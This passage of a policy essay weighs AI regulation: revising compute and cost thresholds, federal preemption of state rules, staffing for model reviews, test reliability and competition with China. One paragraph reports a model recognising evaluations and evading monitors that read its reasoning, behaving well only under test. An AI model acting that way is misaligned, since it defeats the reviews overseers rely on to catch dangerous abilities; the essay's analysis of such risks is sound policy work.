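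A third approach lets a regulator change technical details without a new law. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold this way. That is quicker than legislation, but it gives unelected officials more power, so it suits numbers and test methods better than decisions about what to prohibit.

Numerical thresholds need frequent revision. Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every year. A model that costs $160 million to train today could be matched next year for $80 million, below the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million. The Act would still cover the most advanced models, but not a new model with the old one's abilities. That may be fine for a rule about the most advanced systems, but it's a serious flaw in a rule about a particular dangerous ability.

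Scheduled reviews could also extend a law to near-average systems that it did not originally cover. If incident reports showed that many office systems were misdirecting payments, the legislature could require testing for that. But the legislature would need reports of ordinary failures, which the catastrophic-risk laws do not provide for.

Federal law can stop states from revising the rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed rewrite would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Amodei also wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum. With a federal minimum, companies would face different rules in different states, which is expensive, but a state could correct a federal mistake without waiting for Congress.

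### Objections and replies

Governments may lack the staff to apply these rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least seven models between September and November 2026. If all seven had needed a 30-day review under the American AI Security Act, and each team of reviewers could examine one model at a time, the NSA would have needed three teams to keep up, or five if every review had been extended to 60 days. With fewer teams, the Act's rule on missed deadlines would have let some models through unexamined.

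The duty might not cover smaller models, which would reduce the number of reviews. A government could also license outside organisations to do some of the testing, as Amodei proposes. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer thinks such organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. They could, however, do the parts that need no secret information. Either way, Congress would have to pay for reviewers before the duty began. Senate appropriators have proposed more than $60 million for critical posts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would pass on the Kill Switch Act's orders. That suggests some willingness to spend, though the money is for general cyber defence, not for examining models.

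Tests may also be too unreliable to support legal decisions. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass a review and cause harm later. Zvi expects safety evaluations to become more misleading over time.

An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose ten of every 100 models have a dangerous ability, and a review detects eight of them but also wrongly flags nine of the 90 harmless models. Of the 83 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 2.4% compared with 10% before the review. If models learn to hide the ability and the review detects only four of the ten, about 6.9% of those that pass are dangerous. The review still helps, but a pass is no longer very reassuring. In both cases, more than half of the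 flagged models are harmless. A flag should therefore lead to further tests before a ban, and a model that passes still needs monitoring after release.

The last objection is that a country with strict rules will fall behind one without them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the same proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve an American monopoly. If each government believes the other will use any delay to get ahead, neither will want to adopt strict rules first.

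How much a rule slows a country down depends on which stage of a model's development it applies to. Mathur cites Amodei's estimate that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-day review would use up at most two months of that lead, and the loss would not grow with each model, because the developer could work on the next one during the review. The review might not reduce the lead at all if it took place during the weeks or months when companies already use new models internally.

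A waiting period on using new models for AI research could slow companies much more. If the rule added two months to each six-month cycle, a company would produce three generations of models in two years instead of four. It would lose six months of progress, which equals the American lead on the lower estimate. This is an upper limit, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei argues that the US can protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and he also wants to coordinate with China on safety. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step toward coordination.

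National rules also have limited effect on models from abroad. An NSA review would not stop anyone from downloading a foreign open-weight model. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, but private firms and criminals could still run them.
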